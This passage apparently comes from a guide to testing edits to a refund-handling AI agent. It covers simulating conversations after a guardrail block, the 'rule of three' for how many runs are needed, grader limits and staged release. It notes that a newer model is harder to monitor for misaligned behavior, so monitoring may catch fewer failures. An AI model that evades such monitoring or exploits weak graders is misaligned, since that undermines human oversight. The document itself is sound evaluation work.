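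These starting points are exactly right for a guardrail because the edited agent behaves as the old one did until the first block. Unless customers change, testers can use the old logs to find which conversations lead to a block and how often. They only need to simulate what happens after the block.

The result also provides the score after a block, which off-policy evaluation could not estimate. In the earlier example, the 95% of conversations without a block scored 0.90 on average, so the edited agent's overall score could be anywhere from 0.855 to 0.905. If 300 runs that start after a block score 0.60 on average, the estimate is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.885. Even if the simulated customers are too cooperative and the true score after a block is 0.40, the overall score only falls to 0.875, which still passes. But the developer should report the score after a block separately, because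 the overall average could be acceptable even if many customers never get their money.

Unlike a block, an edit to the weights doesn't take effect at a single moment. To test such an edit, the developer can replay a logged conversation turn by turn until the edited model takes a different kind of action, such as asking for identification where the old model paid, and simulate the rest from that point. This gives the right mix of conversations as long as customers respond to what the agent does and not to its exact wording.

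### How many runs are enough?

If the agent fails in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n independent runs contain no failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Sheahan and Carroll use the same reasoning to say that 100,000 samples have a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a behavior with a true rate of 0.003%.

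If an agent completes 300 sandbox conversations without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But if only 15 of those conversations contained a block, the failure rate after a block could still be as high as 18%. If 300 runs start just after a block and none fail, that limit falls to 1%. Ordinary conversations would take about 6,000 runs to show the same thing, because only about one in 20 contains a block. A single failure in n runs raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the test is still useful.

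The rule assumes that the runs resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Three hundred runs that repeat ten customer scripts don't count as 300 independent runs, because the agent could still fail every time with an eleventh kind of customer. A developer who changes the agent after a failure has to start counting again with new runs.

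Finding a kind of failure that nobody has thought of takes more data than finding a known one. Williams and colleagues assume that their search is certain to detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it appears at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 responses. With the same data, the rule of three would give a limit of about once in 233,000 for a known failure that the graders always recognise.

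### Staged release

A developer can learn how real customers react to an edited agent only by letting it talk to them. In a staged release, the developer gives the agent a small share of conversations, watches them closely, and raises the share if they go well. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar sequence for whole models, which run in sandboxes during research, then inside the company under close monitoring, and then in public. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it monitors all tool use by the public version for misaligned behavior, and that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer therefore can't assume that monitoring will catch as many failures in a new model as in the old one.

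The shop could first run the guardrail silently, recording what it would have blocked but letting every refund through. This checks the rule and the 5% estimate without adding risk, but it doesn't create any new states. Next, the shop could turn on blocking in 1% of conversations, with an employee taking over if the customer is still stuck after a few messages. With 10,000 conversations a day, this would produce about five blocked conversations a day, so collecting 300 would take two months. At 10%, it would take six days.

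The first few dozen of the 300 will already show whether her simulated customers were realistic. If one in five real customers can't confirm their identity and she had assumed one in a hundred, she can correct the simulation and run it again before more customers meet the guardrail. A small release can still miss problems that appear only later, such as dishonest customers learning which wording makes the agent offer a voucher instead of a refund.
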